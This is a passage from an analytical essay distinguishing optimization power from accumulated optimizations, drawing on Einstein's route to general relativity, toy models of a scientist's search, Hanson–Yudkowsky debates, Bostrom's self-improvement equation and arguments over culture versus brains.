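A defender of identity can reply that all these cases draw the system's boundary in the wrong place or measure it at the wrong time. A Corolla has no optimization power on its own, but Toyota has plenty and also holds the designs. A lone student might not understand the wheel, but the whole chain got better at making wheels as its stock grew. The table does no searching during a game, but a search produced it, and we should count that search too.

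Ben Jones took a similar view of computers in the comments under *Optimization*. He counted them as part of humanity's optimization process because people build and use them to serve human ends. He thought he would end up judging optimization by its results.

The reply succeeds for the junkyard and the password, where power changes along with the stock within reach. It also works fairly well for the wheel, because nobody has shown that a chain's stock grew while its ability to build wheels stayed the same.

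Redrawing the system's boundary doesn't work for the Corolla. The identity claim covers every system, and a car is a system with a clear boundary. If the defender may redraw the boundary whenever a system has optimization power without accumulated optimizations, or the reverse, no example could count against the claim. Adding Toyota's engineers to the system does bring in optimization power, but only because engineers can do something with a design that a car can't.

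Extending the time has a different problem. If we count the programmers' work and every later game as one long process, the programmers' score rises each time somebody runs Deep Blue, even after they have all retired. That total may be a good record of what their work has achieved, but it doesn't measure what the programmers or the machine can do today.

Accumulated optimizations can't explain some differences in power, even when we draw the system's boundary as widely as possible. Only one of Will's two identical computers on the Moon has enough energy nearby to get itself out. We can account for this difference by including the surrounding rock in the system, but the heat in that rock is not an improvement anybody made, so the wider system's power depends on something other than accumulated optimizations.

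Some of these cases remain even if the defender compares systems only under standard conditions, with the same amounts of time, energy and raw material. That is a reasonable way to define an ability, and it removes the Moon computers and the lock machine, whose scores differed only with the time it had. But a Corolla with a full tank still has a large stock and hardly any power. The checkers program still plays no better after its library arrives. And given enough time, the searcher still plays the same moves as a table that holds 300 times as many bits.

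A defender of the one-concept view can still make the weaker claim that, under equal conditions, systems that can use more accumulated improvements usually have more power, and that very great power probably never occurs without a long history of improvement. This dependence is compatible with two concepts, because an improvement adds to a system's power only if the system can use it and still has something left to gain.

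## One scientist, several theories

When a scientist produces one theory after another, it is hard to tell whether a new success comes from talent or from earlier results, because both are in the same head. The distinction is easier to draw in chess, where a table of moves and a program that searches for moves are separate machines, so we can compare what each one holds with what it can do. Albert Einstein is a good test case because historians know in unusual detail which ideas he carried from one theory to the next and which he gave up.

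### From special to general relativity

Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Most physicists then believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, although no experiment had detected the Earth's motion through it. The historian John Norton explains in *Einstein for Everyone* that Einstein eliminated the ether because no observation could reveal our motion through it. In the new theory only relative speeds matter, and light has the same speed for every steadily moving observer.

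In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance. This didn't fit special relativity, which has no universal "now". In 1907 Einstein noticed that someone in a small closed room can't tell whether the room is standing on a planet or accelerating through empty space. By 1912 he had concluded that a theory built on this idea needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann and others had developed in the 19th century. He asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, for help.

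Einstein and Grossmann published a first version of general relativity in 1913. It replaced Newton's single gravitational quantity with ten, which together describe the geometry of space and time. But its field equations, which relate that geometry to the matter present, were wrong.

The error showed up in Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but leaves about 43 arcseconds per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso, an engineer, worked out how much of the remainder the new theory could explain. Their first answer was over 1,800 arcseconds, because they used the wrong value for the Sun's mass. The corrected answer was 18. In November 1915 Einstein replaced the field equations and got 43.

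Einstein kept much of the 1913 theory, including the ten quantities and the rule that freely falling bodies follow the straightest available paths. He also reused the method of calculation he had developed with Besso. It starts from a weak gravitational field, uses the result to find a small correction, and then calculates how far the orbit turns on each circuit. Einstein presented the Mercury result only a week after the equations it came from. David Hilbert, a mathematician working on the same problem, congratulated him and envied how fast he could calculate. In *Einstein's Explanation of the Motion of Mercury's Perihelion* (1993), John Earman and Michel Janssen trace much of that speed to the earlier work with Besso.

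Einstein dropped the 1913 field equations and the assumption that weak, unchanging gravity leaves space flat. He also gave up his "hole argument", from which he had concluded that no acceptable theory of gravity could have equations that take the same form in every coordinate system.

Historians disagree about where the new equations came from. In the winter of 1912–13 Einstein had written very similar ones in a notebook, then rejected them because he wrongly thought they couldn't reproduce Newton's results for weak gravity. Norton analyzed this notebook in *How Einstein Found His Field Equations* (1984) and saw the 1915 breakthrough as a return to the abandoned mathematics. Janssen and Jürgen Renn, in *Arch and Scaffold* (2015), argue that Einstein instead changed one definition in his 1913 theory and followed the consequences. They compare that theory to the scaffold on which builders assemble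 an arch.

In both accounts, Einstein had useful earlier work to draw on in 1915, but it did not consist of successful theories. In Norton's account, the most valuable part was an idea Einstein had rejected, and in Janssen and Renn's, it was the framework of a theory that turned out to be false. Measuring his accumulated optimizations by counting successes would leave out both.

### How much did Einstein need Mercury?

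Yudkowsky used general relativity as an example of how far a person can get on very little evidence. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), he argued that Einstein had learned from the known laws of physics what such laws tend to look like, which narrowed the possibilities for the next one. He contrasted this with an imaginary Earth where physicists keep the ether and spend decades adding corrections to Newton, such as one for Mercury's orbit and another for clocks that run fast at high altitude, until somebody unifies them in Einstein's equations.

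Both Earths end up with the same theory, so it has the same score in bits on both. On one Earth the theory came from accumulating observations and patches, and on the other from making better use of the observations already available. The score therefore doesn't show whether the theory's discoverer had great ability or a large stock of observations and patches to draw on.

Yudkowsky went further and wrote that Einstein had reasoned for years "without making any mistakes that would have required further experimental evidence". As far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein had used Mercury only to check the finished theory. Scott Aaronson replied in the comments that the hole argument had led Einstein on a long detour from 1913 to 1915, and that one of the main reasons Einstein turned back was that his prediction for Mercury was too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

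Aaronson was right about the detour, but historians give a slightly different account of its causes. Einstein had already settled for equations that hold only in some coordinates when he came up with the hole argument, which he then took as reassurance that he had no alternative. He had known the figure of 18 arcseconds since 1913 and had kept the theory anyway. In late 1915 he gave the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld three reasons for abandoning it. Its figure for Mercury was wrong, it couldn't treat the effects of rotation as a kind of gravity, as he had wanted, and his mathematical argument for the field equations didn't single them out after all. Reasoning exposed the last two faults, and the observation that exposed the first was decades old.

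The correction takes fewer bits away from Einstein's reasoning than one might expect. Suppose there had been 4,096 possible theories, and that his reasoning reduced them to four, after which observations of Mercury identified the right one. His reasoning would have supplied 10 of the 12 bits. The last two bits would still matter far more than their share of the total suggests, because someone who stopped at four theories and guessed would be wrong three times out of four.

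Another of Yudkowsky's readers thought other people had done most of the narrowing. By 1910 physicists had the conservation laws and mathematicians had the theorems about curved spaces, and this reader wrote that general relativity has only one possible derivation given the right assumptions. Einstein still had to see that he should give up flat space, as he had earlier given up universal time. The number of bits to credit to him again depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the physics of 1800, general relativity includes many bits contributed by James Clerk Maxwell and Riemann, but if it is what a well-read physicist knew in 1912, the theory includes mainly the choice of which assumption to drop. That choice was evidently hard, since so few others made it.

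### Four accounts of one career

Suppose a scientist works on three problems in turn. Each has 1,024 candidate theories, exactly one of which is right, and the scientist has time to test 256 on the first problem. The scientist finds the right theory for all three problems, scoring 10 bits on each. There are at least four ways to describe this record.

One could treat the theories as separate achievements and add up their bits, for a total of 30. This total describes what the scientist did, but it doesn't predict how the next problem will go or show how hard the work was. Finding one right theory among about a billion (2^30) candidates would also score 30 bits, while the three problems have only 3,072 candidates between them. The three problems are much easier because the scientist finds out after each one whether the answer was right. Yudkowsky recognized a similar limit in *Economic Definition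 of Intelligence?*. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio of bits to operations is the same, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed.

Alternatively, one unchanged ability may have produced all three theories. The scientist then has a 25 percent chance of solving each problem, which is an expected score of 2.5 bits, and was lucky to solve all three, which had only a 1 in 64 chance. But if 64 equally able people tried, we should expect about one of them to succeed three times, and that is the person we would have heard of. Yudkowsky warned of this bias, since history books record whoever succeeded first. He still thought chance couldn't explain Einstein, who had succeeded several times in a space of theories too large for guessing.

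Each theory might also make the next one easier to find. Suppose solving the first problem reveals a principle that rules out half the candidates for the second, and the two solutions together rule out three-quarters of the candidates for the third. The scientist still tests 256 theories per problem, but from 1,024 candidates for the first problem, 512 for the second, and 256 for the third.

Finally, the scientist might get better at searching and be able to test 256 theories on the first problem, 512 on the second and 1,024 on the third, even though nothing has ruled out any candidates.

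The chances of success are:

| What changes | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | An unrelated fourth problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Earlier theories narrow the search | 25% | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| The scientist searches faster | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

If earlier theories narrow the search, they supply one bit of the second solution and two of the third, and the scientist's own testing supplies the other 27 of the 30 bits. Those three bits raise the chance of solving all three problems from 1 in 64 to 1 in 8. If the scientist searches faster instead, testing supplies all 30 bits.

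On the three original problems, a growing stock of theories and a growing ability give the scientist the same chances of success, so we can't tell them apart from any list of successes on those problems. The chances differ only on the fourth problem, where the earlier theories are useless. The scientist therefore has to be tested on an unfamiliar problem, like the students who built wheels.

Measuring efficiency doesn't help either. When earlier theories narrow the search, the scientist needs at most 1,024 tests to be sure of solving the first problem and at most 256 for the third. The bits per test have quadrupled, so by Yudkowsky's definition the scientist looks four times as intelligent, even though the scientist's own search ability hasn't changed. Counting the old theories as resources might correct for this, but a reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed that something is a resource only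 if spending it on one goal makes it unavailable for another, which isn't true of a theory. Yudkowsky saw the difficulty himself, asking how much resource he has used if he writes a unique essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories.

Einstein's career involved both stock and ability. The Mercury calculation of 1915 is a clear case of stock, because he did it quickly by using a method he had saved. The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (2024) emphasizes ability, arguing that Einstein was only a bit better than the other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet accomplished far more. That is plausible, but a small advantage could also have grown through stock, if being slightly ahead on one problem gave him the principles he needed for the next.

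His study of curved spaces is harder to classify because it both added to what he knew and let him consider theories he couldn't have written down before. The invented example is set up to keep these effects separate, but a real piece of learning can have both.

### Removing the memory or replacing the scientist

Suppose the scientist forgets each theory as soon as they finish it, and nobody writes it down. If the earlier theories were narrowing the search, the chance of success falls back to 25 percent on every problem. Someone who thinks optimization power is a stock of improvements would expect this drop and would attribute the remaining 25 percent to the scientist's genes and schooling.

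The forgetful scientist, given the same problem three times, might exert 30 bits of optimization and still end up with no theory, like the puzzle machine that keeps nothing between runs.

Forgetting results is also different from losing skill. The psychologist Brenda Milner studied Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting conscious memories after brain surgery. Over three days he became much better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although each day he did not remember having practiced. A scientist with the same condition might get better at searching for theories while forgetting every theory found. If the improved skill counts as part of the stock, then the stock combines changes to the searcher with the results of searching, which the fourth problem was meant to separate.

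Suppose that three scientists take one problem each and pass on a notebook. Each can test 256 theories. The notebook narrows the search, so their chances of success are 25, 50 and 100 percent, the same as for one scientist with a good memory. None of the three has become more able. If an equally able person who hasn't seen the notebook takes the last problem, the chance drops to 25 percent. If the first scientist takes it with the finished notebook, the chance is 100 percent. The group as a whole has gained power over problems of this kind, entirely because of the notebook.

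Much of science works like this. Will, the commenter who imagined being stranded on a desert island, cited Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants as a sign of how useful it is to rely on other optimization processes. Hanson gave the relay even more weight in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*. He wrote that a scientific way of thinking had appeared in many times and places but hadn't been particularly useful by itself. He guessed that industry took off because of networks of science-like specialists, which needed a large and dense economy.

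But a notebook doesn't pass on everything. In *Optimization and the Singularity*, Yudkowsky observed that no existing training in how to think could turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein, and he took this as a sign of how much a few small genetic differences in the brain can do. Training might fail for other reasons, such as starting too late or teaching the wrong things. Still, if the relay's members were getting faster instead of inheriting better notes, a newcomer with the notebook would start again at 25 percent.

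A person who makes unrelated discoveries is the closest real equivalent of the fourth problem. Thomas Young demonstrated the interference of light in the early 1800s and later made some of the first real progress on the Egyptian scripts of the Rosetta Stone. His results in optics couldn't help him rule out readings of a hieroglyph. If power came only from earlier results in the same field, Young should have had the same chance with the Egyptian scripts as any educated beginner, so his success is some evidence of a more general ability. The evidence is weak because we remember Young partly for succeeding in both fields, and most people with two interests don't succeed in both.

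Young may have carried over general habits to his work on hieroglyphs, such as looking for regularities and checking guesses against other texts, and someone who thinks the two concepts are one could point to these. But those habits improved how he searched. The features of physical law that Yudkowsky thought Einstein had learned are much narrower and would not have helped with hieroglyphs.

Accumulated ideas can also reduce a scientist's chances of success. In the invented example, if a mistaken principle rules out the half of the candidates that contains the right one, the scientist can't find it, however fast they work. The hole argument misled Einstein in a similar way from 1913 to 1915. One can exclude the hole argument from the stock because a false principle isn't an improvement, but that doesn't resolve the problem for ideas that help on one problem and hurt on another.

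Einstein's later career may include an example. From the 1920s until his death in 1955, he looked for a theory to unify gravity and electromagnetism and didn't find one, although he knew far more than he had in 1905. He relied heavily on mathematical simplicity, which he believed had led him to the equations of 1915. If Janssen and Renn are right, he overestimated its role in finding them. One reader of *Einstein's Speed* blamed the failure on his method, while another thought he lacked results in quantum physics that others reached only in the 1940s. If the second reader is right, his ability needn't have declined, because no one could have solved the problem with the stock available at the time.

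### Whether the theories lie on one scale

The bits gained by successive theories of the same subject add up only under a single fixed ordering, and it isn't obvious that there is one. The three theories of gravity can be compared on two observations:

| Theory | Extra movement of Mercury's perihelion per century | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's | 0 arcseconds | 0.87 arcseconds, if light consists of particles with weight |
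| Einstein and Grossmann's, 1913 | 18 | 0.87 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |
| Observed | 43 | 1.75 |

Einstein's 1913 theory accounted for Mercury's orbit better than Newton's did, but it was no better at predicting how much the sun bends starlight. Its prediction was about half the true value, though nobody knew this for a while. Bad weather spoiled one attempt to measure the effect during an eclipse in 1912, and the outbreak of war stopped another in 1914. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out how lucky this was for Einstein.

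General relativity is at least as good as its predecessors on both observations, but it has no generally accepted way to say how much gravitational energy is in a particular place. This is a loss compared with special relativity, in which one can say how much energy each region of space contains, and the total for an isolated system stays constant.

Thomas Kuhn thought such losses were normal when one fundamental theory replaces another. One of his examples in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Chemists who held this theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, because they thought all metals contained phlogiston and the ores lacked it. They lost this explanation when they adopted Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen chemistry, which solved other problems. If each of two theories explains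 something the other doesn't, which one ranks higher depends on how much weight we give each explanation.

In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn accepted that science makes progress in solving puzzles. He judged Newton's mechanics a better tool for this than Aristotle's, and Einstein's better than Newton's, so by that measure the steps could add up. But he saw no consistent direction in the theories' accounts of what exists. He thought general relativity was, in some important respects, closer to Aristotle's physics than either was to Newton's.

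In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Karl Popper proposed a way to compare how close theories are to the truth. A new theory is closer than an old one if it keeps all the old theory's true consequences, adds no false ones, and either gains a true consequence or loses a false one. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory.

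1. Suppose the new theory gains a true consequence *t*. It then also implies "*t* and *f*", which is false and which the old theory didn't imply.
2. Suppose instead that it avoids a false consequence *g* of the old theory. The old theory implied "*g* or not *f*", which is true because *f* is false. The new theory can't imply this, because together with *f* it would imply *g*.

Popper's definition can't rank the 1913 theory above Newton's because both are false, and the 1913 theory does worse on one of the definition's criteria. Later philosophers have measured a theory's closeness to the truth by how similar the world it describes is to the actual one. They have to choose which similarities count and how much weight to give each, and defining an outcome space requires a similar choice.

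In *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007), Alexander Bird argues that science progresses by accumulating knowledge rather than by getting closer to the truth. Knowledge requires good grounds as well as truth. He imagines a community that uses a worthless method like astrology to form its beliefs and, by luck, arrives at a series of true ones. Then somebody exposes the method and everyone gives up the beliefs. If progress means getting closer to the truth, the community progressed until the method was exposed and then went backward, which Bird finds absurd. His critics answer that good grounds are valuable as a means of reaching the truth but are not part of progress itself.

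A lucky guess scores as many bits as a well-supported theory of the same rank, so the measure matches the view of Bird's opponents on luck. False theories are also a difficulty for Bird's view, because nobody can know something false. He replies that scientists can still know that a theory is approximately true, and by that standard Newton's successors inherited a great deal of knowledge.

The lack of a common scale is a more serious problem for accumulation than for ability. We can estimate a scientist's ability by ranking the answers to each problem separately and averaging over problems, but to measure how much a line of successive theories has accumulated, we need to rank all of the theories together.

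Whether Einstein took a step backward depends on the scale used to measure progress. In the winter of 1912–13 he set aside nearly correct equations for gravity in his notebook and adopted worse ones. On most measures of closeness to the truth, that was a step backward. In Bird's view he lost no knowledge, since he didn't yet have good grounds for believing the better equations. Over the next two years he learned how to calculate an orbit in curved space and why the 1913 equations failed. Whether his stock grew in that time depends on whether it consisted of theories or of what he learned from them.

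## When stored results raise the ability to find more

Many improvements, like Einstein's study of curved spaces, add to a stock of results and also make it easier to add more. Engineers use accurate machine tools to make more accurate ones, and mathematicians use proven theorems as steps in new proofs. If everything in a stock makes its holder better at adding to it, we may no longer be able to distinguish the stock from the ability to add to it.

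### Stock and effort

Rudolf Laine, whose essays on this subject won the largest award announced in the research group AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, modeled how a civilization's stock depends on its effort. Effort here means direct optimization, or working out answers afresh. The stock consists of past answers that people can reuse. In the simplest version, it is the sum of all past effort:

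*S*(*t*) = the sum of *E* over all times up to *t*

Suppose one unit of effort produces one result, and people put in 100 units every year. They have 1,000 results after ten years and 10,000 after a century, so the stock grows steadily even though the yearly effort stays the same.

Now suppose effort is proportional to the stock. People hold 1,000 results, and each year they can find five new ones for every 100 they hold. They add 50 in the first year, and the stock doubles about every 14 years. Effort doubles just as often, so a historian who recorded only the totals would see the two always rise together.

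They are still different, as two disasters show. If a fire destroys half of a stock of 1,000 results, people find 25 new ones the next year instead of 50. They also find 25 if a plague instead halves their ability to use what they know. After the fire, the stock still grows 5 percent a year, so it returns to 1,000 in about 14 years. After the plague, people still have all 1,000 results, but the stock grows only 2.5 percent a year and takes about 28 years to double.

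Yudkowsky used a similar equation for bonds in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Someone who owns $100,000 of bonds paying 5 percent, and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, has $100,000 × *e*^(0.04*t*) after *t* years. The yearly interest rises from $5,000 to about $7,500 in ten years, although the interest rate hasn't changed. If "optimization power" means results per year, it corresponds to the interest payment and grows with the stock. If it means what someone can do with a given stock, it corresponds to the interest rate and can stay the same.

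Laine also allowed for results that go out of date. If the stock loses 5 percent of its value every year, constant effort that adds 100 results a year can never raise it above 2,000, where losses cancel gains. Such losses affect whether civilizations come to rely more on stored results. With constant effort and no losses, the stock keeps growing relative to effort. If effort grows exponentially, the ratio of stock to effort levels off.

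Laine used Beren Millidge's distinction between direct and amortized optimization. In *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026), Millidge argues that stored answers will become increasingly dominant, though he calls the idea speculative. In Laine's model, this would require fairly specific conditions, such as effort growing slowly and results staying useful.

The model's result is different for individuals. One person supplies a tiny share of the world's effort but can use much of its stock of results. If the population and the stock both double, the world's ratio of stock to effort stays the same, but each person has twice as many results to draw on. Laine thinks this helps explain why education has become more important to individuals over time.

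Sometimes a large effort can replace an inherited stock of results. Laine's example is AlphaZero, a program that took 24 hours to surpass everything people had achieved in the game of Go, without using any of it. But it quickly built a stock of its own by playing against itself and adjusting its neural network after many games, so later games started from what it had learned in earlier ones.

### A searcher that speeds up without changing

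Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 that constant optimization pressure had produced results at an accelerating rate. This claim depends on the searcher staying the same. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he compared the process to jumping from island to island, where good islands tend to be near better ones but "the jumper doesn't change its legs." The legs represent the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection in biology, and the brain in human history.

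Later that year, in *Life's Story Continues*, he divided the speed of optimization into three parts. The slope is how many good alternatives lie near the current design, and how good they are. The resources are what the search can use, such as computing power or the number of animals in a population. The efficiency is how much searching the optimizer gets from those resources.

A stock of past improvements can make new ones easier to find. Suppose an inventor tests 100 changes to a machine every year and two of them work. After some years the machine has better parts, and ten of every 100 changes work. The inventor now finds working changes five times as fast, without having become any better at choosing or testing them. Having more changes to try would not have been enough, because if the good and bad changes had both doubled in number, an inventor who could test only 100 a year would still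 find two that worked.

Farming mainly added resources. Yudkowsky hadn't thought of it as a major innovation until Hanson brought it up. In Yudkowsky's account, knowing how to sow seeds let some regions support a hundred times as many people, though poor nutrition may have made each person slightly worse at solving problems. This account implies that a society's optimization power can rise while that of its individual members falls.

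However, more searchers don't necessarily bring a proportional gain. For one simple model of evolution, Yudkowsky guessed, without doing the math, that the speed of adaptation would increase with the logarithm of the population until the search had covered all the nearby mutations. Increasing the population from 10,000 animals to a million would then make adaptation only one and a half times as fast.

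Efficiency rises when the search process itself improves, as it did in biology with sexual reproduction. One could test for such an improvement by giving the present searcher an old starting point. An inventor who had learned to choose better changes would still work faster on the original machine than before, but one who had sped up only because later machines were easier to improve would slow down again.

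### Hanson's objection

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson granted that changes to the searcher are probably stronger than other innovations, all else being equal. But he objected that Yudkowsky had offered no theory for ranking them so far above the rest, and at least one event besides farming also seemed to conflict with that ranking.

He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them changed how natural selection works, and none introduced a new kind of optimization process. The arrival of human culture was much less noticeable than these events. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that North America's large animals disappeared around the time people arrived.

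Hanson thought more recent history was a clearer test. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have increased growth rates by similar amounts. If a new kind of optimizer matters most, the arrival of humans should have increased growth rates much more than farming or industry did.

Yudkowsky answered in *Observing Optimization* that population growth is a poor measure of optimization. A new kind of wolf that used 10 percent more energy and was 20 percent better at hunting would replace the old kind. But if the number of rabbits were fixed, the land would support fewer wolves, even though selection had added an improvement. He would rather measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change.

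The wolf example is a good reason not to treat Hanson's "realized capability" as the stock of optimizations, but it is less help in defending Yudkowsky's forecast. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed other data. He also asked why anyone should expect a future change to the searcher to speed things up if past changes had not.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant that only such changes matter. Because they are rare, he expected most of the historical record to consist of one ordinary innovation leading to another, some of them huge. Hanson agreed that how much new territory an innovation opens up is also important. By then they disagreed less about what had happened than about how much one could predict from it.

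Hanson later noted, in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), that sex, language, writing and electronic computing did not seem to change the growth rate when they appeared. He suggested that they were important but not sufficient. If so, the ability to find improvements might rise long before the stock of them grows visibly faster, because some other condition is still missing.

### Which changes count as changes to the searcher?

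The strongest doubts about the boundary between the two levels came from Yudkowsky's own examples. He decided it was "a matter of taste" whether the first cells had changed the optimization process. A cell keeps a set of genes together, so they succeed or fail as a group, and keeps the chemicals they produce from drifting away. This doesn't quite change the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, but he thought anyone who counted sex as a change to the process should count cells too.

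DNA was even harder to classify, and Yudkowsky joked that his abstractions were already breaking down. DNA let organisms copy genetic information more accurately, so they could store more of it. It also separated storing information from doing chemical work, which made many new designs possible.

One event can change several things that are still distinct. DNA may have improved both how accurately organisms copy their genes and what share of mutations is useful, but a biologist could in principle measure the two separately, and a change of climate might affect only the second. The boundary between optimization power and accumulated optimizations therefore need not be a matter of taste. If it were, so would any claim that depends on it, such as the claim that optimization pressure stayed constant until sex appeared.

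The human brain raises the same problem. A reader of *Optimization and the Singularity* objected that the brain itself changes as it learns. Blind people can learn to navigate by echoes and can use the visual part of the brain to read Braille, and taxi drivers develop a larger hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The reader asked which part of the brain was supposed to stay fixed.

Yudkowsky told another reader with the same worry that he meant the rules by which the brain rewires itself, not the connections those rules produce. This distinction is consistent, but it oddly places the connections a taxi driver develops by learning thousands of streets in the stock, even though the driver also uses them to plan new routes. Most of what we ordinarily call a person's ability would then count as accumulated learning, and only the learning rules would not.

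Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about the programs of Douglas Lenat, whose Eurisko could modify some of its own rules. According to Hanson's *I Heart Cyc*, Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. So he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, hoping that the system would eventually have enough to read and learn on its own.

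Yudkowsky replied that hardly anything in Cyc was knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random label to see what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, while Cyc could do little besides some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that people would also fail this test, since nobody could hold a conversation if random labels replaced all their words. Yudkowsky then imagined teaching a chimpanzee to hold up three signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" without its knowing what the sentence meant.

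Hanson was right that the test is too strict for knowledge that people use through language. But the chimpanzee's signs show a difficulty in measuring a stock, because later improvements can't build on a sentence that its holder can't use. A library, for example, is a large stock only for people who can read it. What counts as accumulated therefore depends partly on ability, which itself depends partly on what has accumulated.

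### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom put the feedback into a short equation in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In this context, optimization power is the effort spent on improving a system, as *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* explains. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If programmers put in 100 units of work a year and recalcitrance is 20, the system gains five units of intelligence a year. If the system does its own design work, it can put in more work as it becomes more intelligent, so its intelligence grows exponentially as long as recalcitrance stays constant.

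This equation offers unusually good support for the view that ability and accumulation are the same. A system's intelligence at any moment is what it started with plus all its gains so far, so the ability is an accumulated total. But the total includes only improvements to the system itself. If the system proves 1,000 theorems that don't make it smarter, it has a larger stock of results and the same intelligence. Two equally intelligent systems can also improve at different speeds if one gets more outside help.

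Sebastian Benthall complained in *What is optimization power, formally?* that Bostrom never really defines the terms. He called Bostrom's account of optimization power "an empty definition" because, as far as he could tell, the book explains it only through the rate of change and recalcitrance, which are just as vague.

A gain of five units a year fits an optimization power of 100 and a recalcitrance of 20, but it fits 10 and 2 equally well. If growth slows, one can always explain it by saying that recalcitrance has risen. The equation can't be tested until somebody measures at least one of the two independently.

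Researchers could, for example, count hours of work or computer operations. Recalcitrance would then be the number of hours it takes to gain one unit of intelligence. An experiment could estimate that number if researchers agreed on a unit. Benthall suggested looking for better definitions in computational complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require. One commenter suggested using "regret", the gap between what a strategy achieves and what the best possible strategy would achieve. Comparing only strategies that finish within the same time would prevent slow but perfect methods from automatically ranking best.

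Regret also shows that feedback has a limit, because a system can't do better than the best possible strategy. A reader of *Optimization and the Singularity* used sorting as an example. A simple way to sort a million items takes about a trillion steps, and a good one takes about 20 million, roughly 50,000 times fewer. Any method has to look at every item, so no later discovery can cut the number of steps by more than another factor of 20. The reader admitted that thinking might still have much more room for improvement than sorting does, but thought we can't just assume so.

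### Brains or culture?

The gap between humans and other apes is the most important known case in which stored results and the ability to find more grew together. Quintin Pope attributes most of this gap to culture, which preserves some of the learning that other species lose when the animal dies. He estimated that there are 1.2 billion brain updates per human generation, compared with a single round of natural selection. If only one in 10,000 of those updates entered the culture, 120,000 would be kept, and he calculated that culture would then advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

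*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes culture as a way around a bottleneck that had kept discoveries from building up across generations. In this account, human brains did not have to become much better at learning when progress took off. The calculation is only a rough illustration, since an update in the brain may be worth much more or much less than a round of selection, and the figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption.

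Jan Kulveit replied that other species also have ways of passing on what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have "mirror neurons", which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another animal do the same thing. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain. If animals could have gained so much by passing on more, Kulveit asked, why didn't they evolve to do so earlier?

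Kulveit thinks that culture, besides improving how people transmit information, may have started a second evolutionary process, in which habits and ideas compete and spread from brain to brain. That process could then have found useful things such as fire, symbolic language and trade. A commenter replied that without symbolic language, none of the other channels for transmitting information can carry much general knowledge about the world.

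Pope's explanation does not require that other species pass on nothing. Suppose every generation makes 100 discoveries unaided, plus five more for every 100 it inherits, and then passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The stock eventually reaches these levels:

| Share passed on | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 105 discoveries |
| 90% | about 1,640 |
| 95% | 38,000 |
| 96% | grows without limit |

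Even if a species passes on 90 percent of its discoveries, its stock of them eventually stops growing. At 96 percent, the stock never stops growing, even though individuals are no better at making discoveries, because each generation discovers more than it loses.

But a better brain could have the same effect. If the share stays at 95 percent and each generation makes six discoveries for every 100 it inherits instead of five, the stock also grows without limit. We can't tell from the takeoff alone whether memory or ability crossed the threshold.

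Present-day differences between people and chimpanzees don't settle the question either. Human children are exceptionally good at absorbing culture, but this could be a consequence of culture as well as a cause. Once there was something worth learning, natural selection would have favored children who learned it easily. Kulveit compared this to the tameness of chihuahuas. They are much tamer than wolves, but that doesn't show that they came about because their wild ancestors were unusually tame.

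In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to separate the contributions by looking at what was changing in each period. Evolution did not take ten times as long to produce each new stage of larger-brained human ancestors. He admitted this was very oversimplified, but took it as evidence that better brains had not become dramatically harder to find. Agriculture, science and computers came later, when nobody could use the gains to enlarge human brains or speed up neurons, so he counted them as what roughly constant brains can achieve with growing knowledge.

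Dividing history into periods shows what was changing, but not how much credit each change deserves. Knowledge was growing when people invented science, yet as Yudkowsky remarked in 2008, telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve little. Suppose, for illustration, that achievement is ability multiplied by the stock of knowledge, and that humans have three times their ancestors' ability and 100 times their stock. Achievement then rises from 1 to 300. Ability adds 2 of the 299 extra units (less than 1 percent) if it rises first, but 200 (about two-thirds) if the stock rises first.

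Counting doublings avoids this, because ability then contributes about 1.6 doublings and the stock 6.6, regardless of which comes first. But this works only if the two multiply, which nobody has shown. The two can still be distinct even if we are unsure how to share the credit between them, just as a field's length and width are distinct even though it makes no sense to ask how much of its area comes from each.

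### Systems that improve their own design

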